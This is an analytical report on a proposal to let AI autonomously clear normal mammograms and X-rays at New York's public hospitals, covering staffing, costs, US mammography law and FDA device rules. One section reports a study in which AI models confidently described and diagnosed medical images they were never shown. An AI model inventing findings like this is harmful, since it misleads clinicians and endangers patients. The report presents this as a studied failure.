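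Hospitals would also have to decide what "normal" means. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out that the same X-ray can look normal for an elderly patient with lung disease but not for a healthy young adult. They add that a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. A radiologist who knows the patient's symptoms can recommend that scan in the report, which an AI that looks only at the image can't do.

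### Posts freed by clearing X-rays as well

Katz's hospitals treat many emergency patients and inpatients, so the hospital studies are a better guide than the routine checks. The table adds X-rays to the author's estimate for 100 radiologists, first using the Dutch share and then the much higher Moscow share.

| | Share of radiologists' time | Share saved | Posts freed out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
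| Screening mammograms | 8% | 50% | 4 |
| X-rays, at the Dutch rate | 14% | 15% | 2 |
| X-rays, at the Moscow rate | 14% | 55% | 8 |

The total is about 6 posts with the Dutch figure and 12 with the Moscow figure. Both totals assume that AI could clear X-rays of bones, joints and the abdomen as well as it clears chest X-rays, which these studies didn't test. They also treat normal X-rays as if they took as long to read as abnormal ones. The lower total is therefore more realistic, and even that may be too high.

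Few people would call 6 posts out of 100 "a great deal of radiologists". Katz may have meant that AI could replace most of the radiologists who read screening mammograms, which is closer to what the trials support. A small hospital would also find it hard to cut staff after a 6 percent reduction in work. If ten radiologists each have 6 percent less to do, the total reduction is only 0.6 of a post, and the hospital still needs someone on duty at night.

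The remaining work would also become harder. Nash and colleagues warn that radiologists who read only flagged X-rays would see a larger share of subtle and complex cases, tire more and be at greater risk of making errors. They might also lose their sense of what normal looks like. Nash and colleagues suggest more frequent breaks or mixing in some normal examinations, but either would use up some of the time saved. New York's public hospitals train doctors, who need to see normal examinations too.

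A filter could also slow radiologists down on the examinations they still read. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's center for AI in medical imaging, told Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage software can slow radiologists down because they have to work out which of the software's findings are real. This matters most when radiologists read every examination with the AI's marks. Under Katz's plan, the slowdown would affect only the flagged examinations, but those would contain nearly all the marks.

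### Could general AI models read the rest?

CT and MRI take up about half of radiologists' time in the estimate, so replacing a large share of radiologists would require AI that can read those scans too. Companies sell programs for single tasks, such as finding bleeding on a brain scan, but a CT scan of the abdomen can show hundreds of conditions. General AI models, which handle text and images of all kinds, might in principle detect them all.

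Researchers at Ashoka University in India test such models on difficult radiology cases. In the first version of their test, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 got 30 percent of the diagnoses right and qualified radiologists got 83 percent. Two months later, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro reached 51 percent in its web version and 57 percent in another setting, according to *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. Radiologists in training had scored 45 percent.

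The second version, published in mid-2026, tested 16 models on 200 cases. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the scoring. A model rates its confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4. Confident correct answers earn the most points, confident wrong answers lose the most, and "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists earned 988.7 of 2,000 possible points, and the highest-scoring model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, earned 758. Other models tested included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, which was the best at recognising when to leave a case to a doctor.

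Gemini 3 Pro made nearly as many correct diagnoses as the radiologists, so much of the radiologists' lead in points came from knowing when they might be wrong. An AI used as a filter needs that ability, because it has to refer every case it isn't sure about to a radiologist. But the test consists of difficult cases, so it doesn't show how well these models would sort ordinary examinations into normal and abnormal.

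OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 models, and *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026) compares one of them, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, with three other AI models on a wide range of medical tasks. On a scale where 1 is perfect, GPT-6 Luna Decisions scored 0.95 for pneumonia in children, 0.73 for findings on chest X-rays and 0.65 for checking the position of tubes and lines. Two of the other models scored 0.77 on the chest X-ray findings. GPT-6 Luna Decisions also scored 0.96 on a mammography task, but the task was to recognise the angle of the picture, not to find cancer. These scores compare the models with each other, so they don't show whether any of them matches a radiologist.

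*ABRA* (2026) tested AI agents in the kind of image viewer that radiologists use, and they could operate the software but couldn't reliably find abnormalities. When the agents were given the correct findings and only had to enter them, GPT-5.4 scored 0.98 out of 1 for marking abnormalities, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.00. When they had to find the abnormalities themselves, their scores fell to 0.03 and 0.02. Gemini 3 Flash did best on that task, with 0.25. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both have newer successors, so the gap may have narrowed since.

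Specialised systems may be able to do radiologists' work before general models can. In *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (2026), Neuro-VL, a model built for brain scans, outperformed leading general models at finding and describing abnormalities, and could also compare a new scan with earlier ones. Its developers argue that general models lack access to the private hospital images needed for medical expertise. If they are right, hospitals may have to wait for a good system for each part of the body, and AI would take over CT and MRI gradually.

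### Diagnoses from images that did not exist

Several critics of Katz cited a Stanford study in which AI models described images they had not been shown. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions about images, with the images removed. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing images more than 60 percent of the time. With the extra instructions that researchers commonly use in such tests, most models did so 90 to 100 percent of the time.

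The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose several kinds of medical image, including a chest X-ray and a brain MRI, without giving it any image. They asked 200 times for each kind. The model sometimes answered that the image was normal or gave no diagnosis, but overall it named a disease more often. Some of the conditions it named, such as a heart attack, would have needed urgent treatment.

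The researchers then measured how much the images contribute to test scores. Across six widely used tests, four models kept an average of 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy when the images were missing. The wording of a question and its answer options often contains clues that a reader would not notice. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. Without the images, it beat all the leading models on new questions from the same collection and outscored radiologists by more than 10 percent on average.

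In *America's Largest Hospital System Ready to Start Replacing Radiologists With AI*, Wilkins uses the study as evidence that Katz's plan would be a disaster, and says Katz wants to replace radiologists with "visual language AI models". Katz isn't reported to have said that. The mammography products in the trials score images and don't answer written questions, so they can't guess from the wording. The evidence for them also comes from comparing their scores with actual cancer diagnoses, which a model that ignored the images could not predict nearly as well.

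The study undermines claims that general models have overtaken radiologists when those claims rest on question-and-answer tests. It also describes a danger for hospitals that use such models, which may write a convincing report even if an image fails to upload. When an IT fault in Aberdeen kept images from reaching the AI, people still read them. A hospital that relied on a general model would need a separate check that every report matched an actual image.

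### Ten years of predictions

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, argued in 2016 that people should "stop training radiologists" because AI would read images better within five to ten years. In 2023, he said he had been "off by a factor of two", according to AuntMinnie's *The John Henry Generation*. Doubling his forecast would put the change between 2026 and 2036, so the revised forecast has not yet failed. But The Decoder reports that he also had to back away from the claim itself, because he had treated radiology as only image analysis.

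American programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and radiologists earned an average of $520,000, the second-highest pay of any medical specialty, according to *Hospital CEO Says He Would Replace Radiologists with AI Right Now*. Someone who started training in 2025 will finish around 2030, so hospitals that want fewer radiologists in the 2030s would have to decide soon how many to train, with little evidence about which scans AI will be able to read by then.

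Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, revived the argument shortly before Katz's panel by claiming that AI had surpassed radiologists at reading scans. Radiologists criticised him too. The Indian test doesn't support his claim for general models, even though Anthropic's model came first among the 16. His claim is closer to the truth for screening mammograms alone, where AI did about as well as the average radiologist in some studies.

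Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has used radiology to argue the opposite about jobs. Both men run companies that gain from wider use of AI. Huang says AI made reading scans faster, so hospitals could treat more patients and needed more radiologists. The number of radiologists billing Medicare for outpatient imaging did grow by 1.2 percent a year from 2013 to 2020, according to Khurana and Sharpe. But that doesn't show AI caused the growth, and few hospitals used it for much of that period.

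### A shortage of radiologists

Most recent accounts describe a shortage of radiologists. *Addressing Radiology's Workforce Crisis* (Siddiqui, November 2026) described the shortage as ongoing while the number of scans continued to rise. According to Fox News Radio's *AI Eases Nevada's Severe Radiologist Shortage* (2026), Nevada has only nine radiologists per 100,000 people, and clinics there use AI for administrative work while doctors make the final diagnosis.

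Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) reports that an aging population and rising cancer rates are increasing the demand for scans. It quotes the radiologist Andrew Moriarity, who compares medical AI to early self-driving cars, which needed twice as many people as an ordinary car. He expects medical AI to succeed eventually but thinks that, in that comparison, it is "much closer to 2010" than to 2026.

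The wait for radiologists' reports has grown by 113 percent, and 87 percent of that increase came in 2022 and 2023, according to Hall (2026). Such a sudden jump may have a temporary cause, such as scans postponed during the pandemic or doctors leaving afterwards, so the shortage may not last. While it lasts, a hospital can use AI to shorten the wait without losing any staff.

### What happens to the time saved

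The same saving can have different effects on jobs. Suppose AI does the work of 6 radiologists in the hypothetical department, which has 100 posts. If 10 of those posts are vacant, the AI covers more than half of the gap, and nobody loses a job. The hospital might still save money on overtime or temporary doctors.

If every post is filled and demand stays the same, the hospital can leave 6 posts empty as people retire or move away, without dismissing anyone. This comes closest to what Katz described. Radiologists would then have reason to fear AI even if no hospital announced that it was replacing them.

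If demand grows, the saving only delays the need to hire. Radiologists' outpatient claims to Medicare rose by 1.7 percent a year from 2013 to 2020, a rate that would use up a saving of 6 posts in less than four years. Measured in work units, however, the increase was only 0.25 percent a year, and the saving would last about 25 years. The period ended in the first year of the pandemic, when many patients put off scans, so the lower figure probably understates the usual growth.

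Cheaper and faster reading can also create more work for radiologists. If the New York system used the savings to screen more women, as Katz hopes, radiologists would have more flagged mammograms to read and more recalls and biopsies to carry out. AI that finds more suspicious spots can also add work without more screening, as in Córdoba. But the filter at Johns Hopkins would have reduced recalls, so AI could either increase or decrease this follow-up work.

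Jack Brunner, the head of radiology for Los Angeles County's public health system, called Katz's suggestion unrealistic and unhelpful, AuntMinnie reported. Brunner once worked under Katz's deputy there, and his system, like Katz's, is large and serves many low-income patients. He is therefore familiar with hospitals like Katz's, though he also speaks for the profession whose jobs are at stake.

The radiologists whom Diagnostic Imaging interviewed about Katz's remark expect their work to change. Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI* quotes Andrew Del Gaizo as saying that radiologists adapt. Rad AI employs Del Gaizo and sells software to radiologists, so it has an interest in their keeping their jobs. In a second interview, he and Nicholas Galante discussed the pressures on the profession. Hall reported that there are more scans, each scan has more images, cases are more complex,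 and the number of radiologists has stayed flat or fallen.

Their expectation fits the estimate, in which radiologists would still do 88 to 94 percent of the current work. The estimate doesn't show whether hospitals will employ fewer radiologists. A hospital could give its radiologists more time with patients and referring doctors, as Galante hopes, or keep their role much the same and hire fewer of them. Katz spoke of "major savings", which suggests he would hire fewer.

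## How much money a hospital would save

Katz's hospitals need to save money. *Report on the Fiscal 2027 Executive Plan*, a City Council analysis (Mahadevan, 2026), puts the overall budget of NYC Health + Hospitals at $13.13 billion for the fiscal year ending in June 2027. Katz told the Council that he expected to close fiscal 2026 with an operating margin of $134 million, or 1 percent, and enough cash for about 22 days (*FY27 Executive Budget Hearing*, 2026). He expected operating losses from fiscal 2028 to 2030, as the federal law H.R. 1 makes it harder for patients to keep Medicaid coverage.

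Katz also said the system was on course to meet its fiscal 2026 target of $472 million from financial initiatives. In its budget plan, the city cuts its subsidy to the hospitals by $25.8 million in fiscal 2027 and expects them to make up the difference with less overtime, fewer temporary staff, better revenue collection and rebates from contractors. "Major savings" in a system of this size would presumably mean at least tens of millions of dollars a year.

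### Who employs the radiologists

The hospital system directly employs few of its doctors. Mahadevan counts only 178 physicians among its 43,580 full-time positions in early 2026, not including 2,661 residents (doctors in training). Most of the other doctors work for affiliates: New York University (NYU), Mount Sinai, the State University of New York and a group called PAGNY. Contracts with these affiliates covered the equivalent of about 3,140 full-time physicians in fiscal 2024, according to NYC Health + Hospitals' *Medical and Professional Affairs and Information Technology Committee* (2025), a set of board papers.

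The system organizes the contracts by hospital rather than specialty, so their totals don't show what it spends on radiologists. The NYU contract cost $634 million in fiscal 2025 for all specialties. Under it, the system mostly reimburses NYU for staff pay, benefits and overhead. The system also raised base pay in several specialties, including radiology, to compete with other employers.

The number of mammograms is easier to estimate. The hospitals performed 97,184 in fiscal 2009, including diagnostic ones, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the Health and Hospitals Corporation’s Provision of Mammogram Services*. The system, then called HHC, reported more than 103,000 for 2014 (HHC 2015). The number may well be higher today, but an example based on 100,000 screening mammograms should be close to the whole system's total for a year.

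### What clearing 61,300 mammograms would save

This example is the author's own. It starts from the national average Medicare fees listed in Hologic's *Mammography Coding Guide* (2026). For a screening mammogram with tomosynthesis, Medicare pays $63.11 for the physician's work, made up of $35.25 for the ordinary mammogram and $27.86 for the 3D images. It pays another $115.47 for the machine, the technologist and the building, and AI reading would not change those costs.

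The other assumptions are:

- The AI clears 61,300 of the 100,000 examinations, the same share as at Johns Hopkins.
- The AI licence costs $10 per examination, and the hospital pays it for all 100,000 because the AI has to score every one. This price is a guess.
- Monitoring costs $340,000. That pays for one analyst at $150,000 and for radiologists to check one in 20 of the cleared examinations at the Medicare fee.
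- Each recall costs $165, the full Medicare rate for a diagnostic mammogram of one breast with tomosynthesis. Ultrasounds and biopsies would add to this.
- Radiologists recall 12.8 percent of women to begin with, as at Johns Hopkins. An increase of 14.8 percent, as in AITIC, means about 1,900 more recalls.

The last column uses the Johns Hopkins estimate that a filter would prevent about 5,200 recalls.

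| Per 100,000 mammograms, in $ million | Recalls unchanged | Recalls 14.8% higher | 5,200 fewer recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician's fees for cleared examinations | 3.87 | 3.87 | 3.87 |
| AI licence | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Monitoring | −0.34 | −0.34 | −0.34 |
| Recalls | 0 | −0.31 | +0.86 |
| Net saving | 2.53 | 2.22 | 3.39 |

The extra recalls affect the saving less than one might expect from the dispute about them. The price of the licence has a larger effect. If recalls didn't change, a price of about $35 per examination would eliminate the whole saving. The saving also depends on the use of tomosynthesis (3D mammography). With 2D mammograms, for which the physician's part is only $35.25, the net saving falls to about $0.9 million. NYC Health + Hospitals (2024) reported new 3D machines at three of its community health centers.

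If the AI could read only nine examinations in ten, as in Aberdeen, the saving would shrink by about $0.4 million. Fees may also fall a little. *CMS Finalizes Practice Expense Methodology Change*, a news item from the American College of Radiology, gives the rates Medicare proposed for 2027. At those rates, the physician's part would be about $62.

A saving of $2.5 million is about 0.02% of the system's budget. NYC Health + Hospitals (2025) expects to save more, $3.06 million a year, from better machines for managing its linen. It also saved $50 million by halving the number of inpatient claims that insurers denied.

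### Why a fee saved is not always a salary saved

Even $2.5 million probably overstates the savings for Katz's hospitals, because they or their affiliates receive the Medicare fee rather than pay it. An insurer would save the full $63.11 per reading, as would a hospital that buys individual readings from an outside practice at about that price. A hospital that pays its radiologists salaries saves money only if the lighter workload lets it leave a post empty, cut overtime or do without a temporary doctor.

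A filter would save radiologists about 1,300 hours of reading per 100,000 mammograms, or 0.7 of a full-time post, based on the earlier estimate of reading times. If a radiologist costs $650,000 a year, which is the average pay of $520,000 plus a quarter for benefits and overhead, those hours are worth roughly $0.47 million, compared with $3.87 million in fees.

In the next table, the cost of each recall is 15 minutes of a radiologist's pay plus Medicare's payment for the machine and staff. Monitoring costs less than before because salaried radiologists do the checks.

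| Per 100,000 mammograms, in $ million | Recalls unchanged | Recalls 14.8% higher | 5,200 fewer recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' reading time | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| AI licence | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Monitoring | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| Recalls | 0 | −0.36 | +0.99 |
| Net saving or loss | −0.70 | −1.06 | +0.29 |

On these figures, the hospital loses money unless the AI reduces recalls. If American radiologists take twice as long over each mammogram as the German ones did, each result improves by about $0.45 million, and halving the licence price adds another $0.5 million. With both changes, the hospital saves money or roughly breaks even in all three columns. Even then, it's hard to find plausible numbers that would produce "major savings".

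The two tables differ so much partly because the fee also covers a practice's expenses and malpractice insurance. Medicare sets the fee, and a radiologist who reads quickly can earn far more in fees in an hour than that hour costs in salary. A radiology department may therefore not want to lose screening mammograms.

If insurers refused to pay the physician's part when no physician had read the images, a hospital that adopted Katz's plan would lose up to $3.87 million in fees while saving half a million dollars in salaries. The loss would be smaller in New York's public hospitals, because Medicaid usually pays less than Medicare and many of their patients have no insurance.

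At South Brooklyn Health, one of the system's hospitals, the affiliate PAGNY held the contract for neurosurgery. It charged a 3 percent administration fee and kept the money from billing for the surgeons' work, according to the board papers. The hospital wanted to contract with the surgeons directly so that it could keep that income. If an affiliate collects the radiologists' fees in the same way, replacing radiologists with AI would reduce the affiliate's income rather than the hospital's, and the affiliate would probably ask for more money elsewhere in the contract.

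However, the system is also the insurer for some patients, because it owns MetroPlusHealth, a health plan that had about 692,000 members in March 2025. If MetroPlusHealth didn't have to pay a fee, the money would stay within the system, which would transfer less from its insurer to its hospitals.

Katz's hospitals also have a better chance than most of turning time saved by AI into fewer radiologist posts. Steven Pulitzer, who heads radiology across the system, told a board committee in May 2025 that his department had moved all its sites onto one platform, so a radiologist can read scans for several hospitals from one place. Small time savings across 11 hospitals could then add up to the work of whole posts.

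Pulitzer already expected this pooling to make the department smaller, even without AI clearing mammograms. Some of the slack that Katz hopes to remove may therefore be gone by the time the rules change. Demand for scans was also rising. Pulitzer's department had handled about 10 percent more emergency and urgent inpatient imaging with about 4 percent more money.

### The money saved for each missed cancer

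Neither table includes a cost for the cancers that a filter would miss. A cost-effectiveness analysis accounts for them by comparing the money saved with the health gained or lost, usually measured in years of healthy life.

A simple calculation, again the author's own, compares using the AI as a filter with using it to assist radiologists. The hospital pays for the AI either way, so the comparison excludes the licence fee. For every 100,000 women, at the Johns Hopkins rates, the filter would miss at least 33 cancers that radiologists would have found, and it would prevent about 5,200 recalls. The hospital would save $4.39 million at Medicare's fees, or about $133,000 per missed cancer. A hospital that pays salaries would save $1.29 million, or about $39,000 per missed cancer.

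If women lost an average of one year of healthy life per missed cancer, those would also be the savings per healthy year lost. The loss could be much smaller for women who come back the next year and much larger for those who don't. The figure of 33 could easily be half or twice as large. The calculation also leaves out the cost of treating cancers found late, some of which falls on the hospital when the patient is uninsured, and the benefit to the 5,200 women who would be spared worry and lost working time.

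The lower figure is more relevant for Katz. By that figure, the filter looks like a poor bargain unless most of the missed cancers are harmless or are found soon afterwards.

### Brunner's objection

Jack Brunner, the Los Angeles County radiology chief who called Katz's suggestion unrealistic, also argued that replacing radiologists would save too little. Radiology labor, he said, made up less than 1 percent of his department's $9.2 billion budget. The department faced a projected structural deficit of $1.2 billion within four years, mostly because of cuts in federal and state funding. On stage, Brunner asked whether replacing radiologists would rescue the system's underlying finances and answered, "Likely not."

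His arithmetic is correct. One percent of $9.2 billion is $92 million, so doing without every radiologist in the county's hospitals would cover less than 8 percent of the deficit, even if the AI cost nothing. That saving would still improve the bottom line, so AuntMinnie overstates the case when it concludes otherwise, and Brunner's quoted words don't go that far.

Brunner also pointed out that the county's revenue is largely fixed. It gets a set amount for looking after its patients, so AI can help financially only by cutting costs, and faster reading won't bring in more money. But fixed revenue also removes one of the problems in New York, because the hospital loses no fees when a doctor stops reading mammograms. Los Angeles might therefore keep more of the savings from each cleared mammogram than a hospital that bills for each examination.

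If radiologists take up a similar share of the budget in New York, they cost at most about $131 million a year, almost exactly the system's operating margin. Katz didn't propose to replace all of them. The earlier estimate was that AI could free about 4 in 100 radiologist posts by clearing mammograms, or 6 if it also cleared X-rays. That would save at most $5 million to $8 million a year, before the cost of the AI. Brunner's objection is therefore stronger against the plan Katz described than against the extreme case Brunner chose.

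### Small savings and thin margins

Katz could reply that no single measure closes a deficit. Hospitals reach a target like $472 million by adding up many small items, and $5 million would be about 4 percent of a $134 million margin. That is reasonable, but it would justify anything that saves $5 million, and most of the alternatives, such as the linen machines, don't involve missing cancers.

A small hospital would find it harder to achieve Sandra Scott's "game-changer" because it would spread the fixed costs over fewer mammograms. If a hospital screened 10,000 women a year, paid the Medicare fee for each reading and still needed one analyst to monitor the AI, it would save about $120,000. It could save more by sharing the analyst with other hospitals, which might be a good reason for safety-net hospitals to act together.

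Scott's case is better if her hospitals have vacant posts, because the hours AI frees could then replace expensive temporary doctors first. In Katz's system, the room for such savings seems limited. Temporary doctors and subcontractors made up only about $13 million of the $634 million NYU contract in fiscal 2025, across all specialties, and the board papers show that the system was already trying to rely on them less.

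### Whether faster reading would widen access

Katz's other financial argument was that AI could help more women get screened. His system has been working on that for years, mainly by making it easier to have the images taken:

- It spent about $20 million to add imaging, including mammography, at ten sites across the city. Radiology Business' *NYC Health + Hospitals investing $20M to expand radiology services across city* reports that it expected 42,500 more visits a year as a result.
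- In August 2024, it sought an outside company with several imaging centers to take some of its outpatients, according to The City Record's *Enterprise Radiology Supplementary Patient Access Program* (2024).
- MetroPlusHealth helped two sites to call patients and schedule mammograms. Their screening rates rose by 11.67 and 5.82 percentage points in a year.
- Queens Hospital holds a screening event every Mother's Day, which NYC Health + Hospitals (2026) describes as a tradition.

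Pulitzer told the board committee that patients waited longer at the main hospitals while outpatient sites had open appointments. His answer was to move patients to those sites. None of these measures suggests that a lack of people to read the images kept women from being screened. The phone calls were probably cheap, and they raised screening more than AI reading is likely to.

Savings from AI could still pay for such measures, unless little or nothing is left after the hospitals pay for the AI. At the Medicare fee, one year's saving of $2.5 million would cover about an eighth of the $20 million expansion. That would be enough for roughly 5,300 more imaging visits a year, but not for the staff to run them.

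Hospitals would still have the radiologists' time, and Katz's case for access is strongest here. 1,300 hours is enough for about 5,200 recall appointments of 15 minutes each, or two-fifths of the recalls from 100,000 mammograms. That could shorten waits like the five-week one at the safety-net hospital that tried fast-tracking. A hospital would also need technologists and available machines, and it could not cut its radiologists' posts.

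More screening could also bring in money. Medicare pays up to $115.47 for the machine and staff for each additional mammogram, regardless of who or what reads the images. New York State also uses breast screening as one of its measures for judging insurance plans, and MetroPlusHealth received a significant payment when one of its plans earned the top rating. A hospital with idle machines could gain more by filling them than by dismissing radiologists. It can use each hour of a radiologist's time that AI frees to see more patients or to reduce its payroll, but not both. Katz spoke as if one plan would deliver both access and savings.

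## The American rules that require a physician to read

Katz suggested pressing New York State to change its regulations. The state can't exempt mammograms, because a federal law requires a doctor to interpret every one, and states may add to that requirement but not relax it. The law doesn't cover other X-rays, so state rules matter more for those. For either kind of image, a hospital would also need software that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of medical devices, has authorised to work without a doctor. By early December 2026, the FDA had apparently authorised none.

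### The Mammography Quality Standards Act

Under the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992, a hospital needs a federal certificate to take mammograms or have them interpreted. To keep it, the hospital must meet standards in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code. Two of these standards, which make no exception for normal results, rule out Katz's plan. A physician certified in reading mammograms must interpret each one, and the hospital must produce a written report of every examination, "signed by the interpreting physician".

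The FDA's *Quality Standards and Certification*, in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, requires each mammography report to include "the name of the interpreting physician who interpreted the mammogram". That physician needs a state medical licence and at least 60 hours of education in mammography, and must normally have read 240 examinations under supervision within six months. After that, the physician must read at least 960 every two years. Software can't hold a medical licence, so it can't qualify as an interpreting physician, however accurate it becomes.

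Under the Act, a doctor from another specialty can qualify to read with three months of formal training instead of board certification, if they meet the other requirements. Few internists would have time for that. Still, reading "without a radiologist", as Katz put it, is legally much easier than reading without a doctor.

A hospital couldn't avoid the rules by sending the images to an AI company elsewhere. The hospital that takes the mammogram is responsible for meeting the standards wherever the interpretation happens, and the Act expressly covers the "initial interpretation".

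A hospital might instead have a radiologist sign the AI's normal reports without opening the images. The Act sets no minimum reading time, but a doctor who never looked at a mammogram hasn't interpreted it in any ordinary sense. A quick look would probably be enough. In Germany's PRAIM study, radiologists averaged 39 seconds on such examinations. An American hospital could have its radiologists read low-scoring examinations quickly, which would save some time and still give them a chance to catch the AI's mistakes.

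#### Exceptions and trials

The regulations allow the FDA to approve an alternative to one of its standards if the alternative is at least as effective in assuring quality. The applicant must also show either that the alternative applies too narrowly to justify changing the regulation or that it would benefit health so much that waiting for a change would be an unjustifiable risk. NYC Health + Hospitals could apply because it runs mammography facilities. New York State could also apply, but only for alternatives to the standards on staff qualifications.

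The FDA probably can't use this procedure to allow the autonomous reading that Katz wants. It can vary details that it wrote itself, such as the 240 supervised examinations, but an agency can't normally waive a requirement that Congress put in the Act.

The rules might be slightly looser for a trial. The FDA's definition of mammography excludes breast X-rays taken with an investigational mammography device in a study that follows the agency's rules for experimental devices. Software that reads ordinary mammograms may not count as such a device, so researchers who wanted no physician to read the mammograms cleared by AI would need to ask the FDA first.

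#### Side effects of the reading rules

Other parts of the regulations assume that a doctor reads every examination. Each year, a hospital must calculate the recall rate, the cancer detection rate and the share of women with suspicious results who turned out to have cancer, for each physician and for all of them together. None of these figures directly measures missed cancers. A hospital must look back at earlier mammograms when it learns that a former patient has breast cancer, but it may never learn of a diagnosis made elsewhere. If AI cleared most examinations, these reviews could not show how many cancers the AI had missed.

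Some radiologists could also struggle to meet the minimum of 960 examinations in two years. If AI cleared 61 percent of screening mammograms, as at Johns Hopkins, a radiologist who now reads fewer than about 2,500 in two years would fall below the minimum unless diagnostic mammograms made up the difference. A small hospital might have to assign the remaining work to fewer radiologists or send it elsewhere.

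#### Penalties, and the limits of state power

The Act sets fines of up to $10,000 for each failure to comply substantially with the standards, or for each day of noncompliance. At the daily rate, one facility that broke the rules all year could owe $3.65 million, more than the $2.5 million a year that the whole New York system might save at Medicare's fees. The government can also suspend or revoke a facility's certificate. After a revocation, nobody who owned or operated the facility at the time of the violation may own or operate another mammography facility for two years, so a violation at one clinic could in principle close every site under the same owner.

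New York can't waive the federal requirement that a doctor interpret every mammogram, even by repealing all its own mammography rules. The U.S. Code preserves state laws on mammography only if they are "at least as stringent" as the federal rules. A state can take over certifying facilities, but it then has to enforce the federal requirements.

### How the FDA defines radiology software

The FDA regulates software by its intended use, meaning what the maker says it is for. Four of its categories cover programs that mark, grade or prioritise images. The definitions below are from AGORA's *Medical image analyzer*, the eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, the government's official journal, the Federal Register (2020), and CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces the regulations.

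| Category | What the software does | The clinician's part |
|---|---|---|
| Medical image analyzer | Marks areas that may be abnormal | The software is "not intended to replace the review by a qualified radiologist" |
| Diagnostic software for suspicious lesions | Assesses how suspicious a lesion looks | The clinician decides on diagnosis and treatment |
| Detection and diagnosis software | Finds and assesses abnormalities | The clinician still reviews the whole examination |
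| Triage and notification software | Alerts clinicians to urgent images | The software "does not remove cases from a reading queue" |

Katz's filter would do what the last definition excludes. Triage software can flag one woman's images for a radiologist to read first, but the other images stay in the queue. Marking software isn't meant for triage.

A doctor can often use an authorised device for a purpose its maker never listed. Doctors have less freedom to do this in mammography, because FDA regulations require every device used in it to be authorised for "that intended use". A hospital that filtered mammograms with a device authorised only to aid radiologists would therefore risk breaking this rule as well as the one requiring a physician to read mammograms.

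The categories also determine what makers have to prove. For the three that assist with reading, a maker must show that clinicians perform better with the software than without it, and must also test the software on its own. The FDA therefore already has some evidence of how well these products perform alone. But makers may include extra cancers or unusual cases in the test images, so the results are a poor guide to how many cancers a filter would miss in ordinary screening.

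Most of these products reach the market through a 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A program that reports on mammograms without a doctor would have a new intended use, and these categories contain no equivalent product. Its maker would probably need either a De Novo authorisation, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, or the stricter approval that the FDA requires for high-risk devices.

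#### What the FDA has authorised

DenseBreast-info's *FDA-Approved AI Tools for Breast Cancer Screening* (2026), revised in July, lists nine products. They measure breast density, detect possible cancers or predict a woman's risk, and one can also prioritise examinations. None has permission to clear a mammogram on its own. Vara, whose software the PRAIM study tested, has a European certificate, but it has no legal force in the United States.

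Authorisations later in the year didn't change this. Hall (2026) reported in *Mammography News* that in November the FDA cleared DeepHealth's Mammo Risk, which estimates a woman's chance of developing breast cancer over the next three to five years. Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Roundup of FDA News* (2026) mentions a new program for CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis that looks for nine findings but only helps to prioritise scans.

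The FDA creates new device categories when a maker asks for one and has the evidence. In May 2025, it gave the company Clairity a De Novo authorisation for software that predicts breast cancer risk from images, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*. About 18 months later, Mammo Risk obtained a 510(k) clearance for a similar use. Autonomous readers could follow the same pattern, with the first company facing the harder task and later ones gaining clearance more easily. But Clairity's software isn't intended to detect cancer or guide how anyone reads the images, so the FDA had a much easier decision to make.

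The FDA hasn't accepted AI results in radiology that no doctor checks, but it doesn't rule out newer AI in itself. Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Roundup of New FDA Clearances and Approvals* (2026) includes a generative model for chest X-rays that handles both images and text.

### IDx-DR, the AI that reads without a specialist

The FDA has accepted such a result in another field. In April 2018, it authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the agency's decision summary, which shows what the maker had to do.

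The company asked for permission for IDx-DR to do one narrow task, which is to examine adults with diabetes who have never been diagnosed with retinopathy, using one model of camera. Someone at an ordinary clinic takes two photographs of each eye. If the software reports more than mild disease, the patient goes to an eye specialist. If the result is negative, the patient should be tested again in the future. If the images aren't good enough to give a result, the clinic must repeat the test or refer the patient.

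The maker tested the system in 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The people taking the photographs had never done so before and received four hours of training. Professional photographers then took more detailed pictures of the same eyes, and three experienced readers graded them without seeing the AI's result. The trial's minimum targets were 85 percent for sensitivity and 82.5 percent for specificity. Among the 819 patients with usable results, IDx-DR reached 87.4 percent sensitivity and 89.5 percent specificity.

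The FDA approved the test three months after the application, although the software had missed 25 of 198 patients with the disease, about one in eight. The agency required training for the people taking the photographs, warnings about what the test can't detect, and a written plan for deciding which software changes would need a new application.

#### The same path for mammograms

A company following this path would start with an equally narrow request, perhaps limited to women over a certain age who have no symptoms or implants and are screened on specified types of mammography machine. A radiologist would still read all other mammograms.

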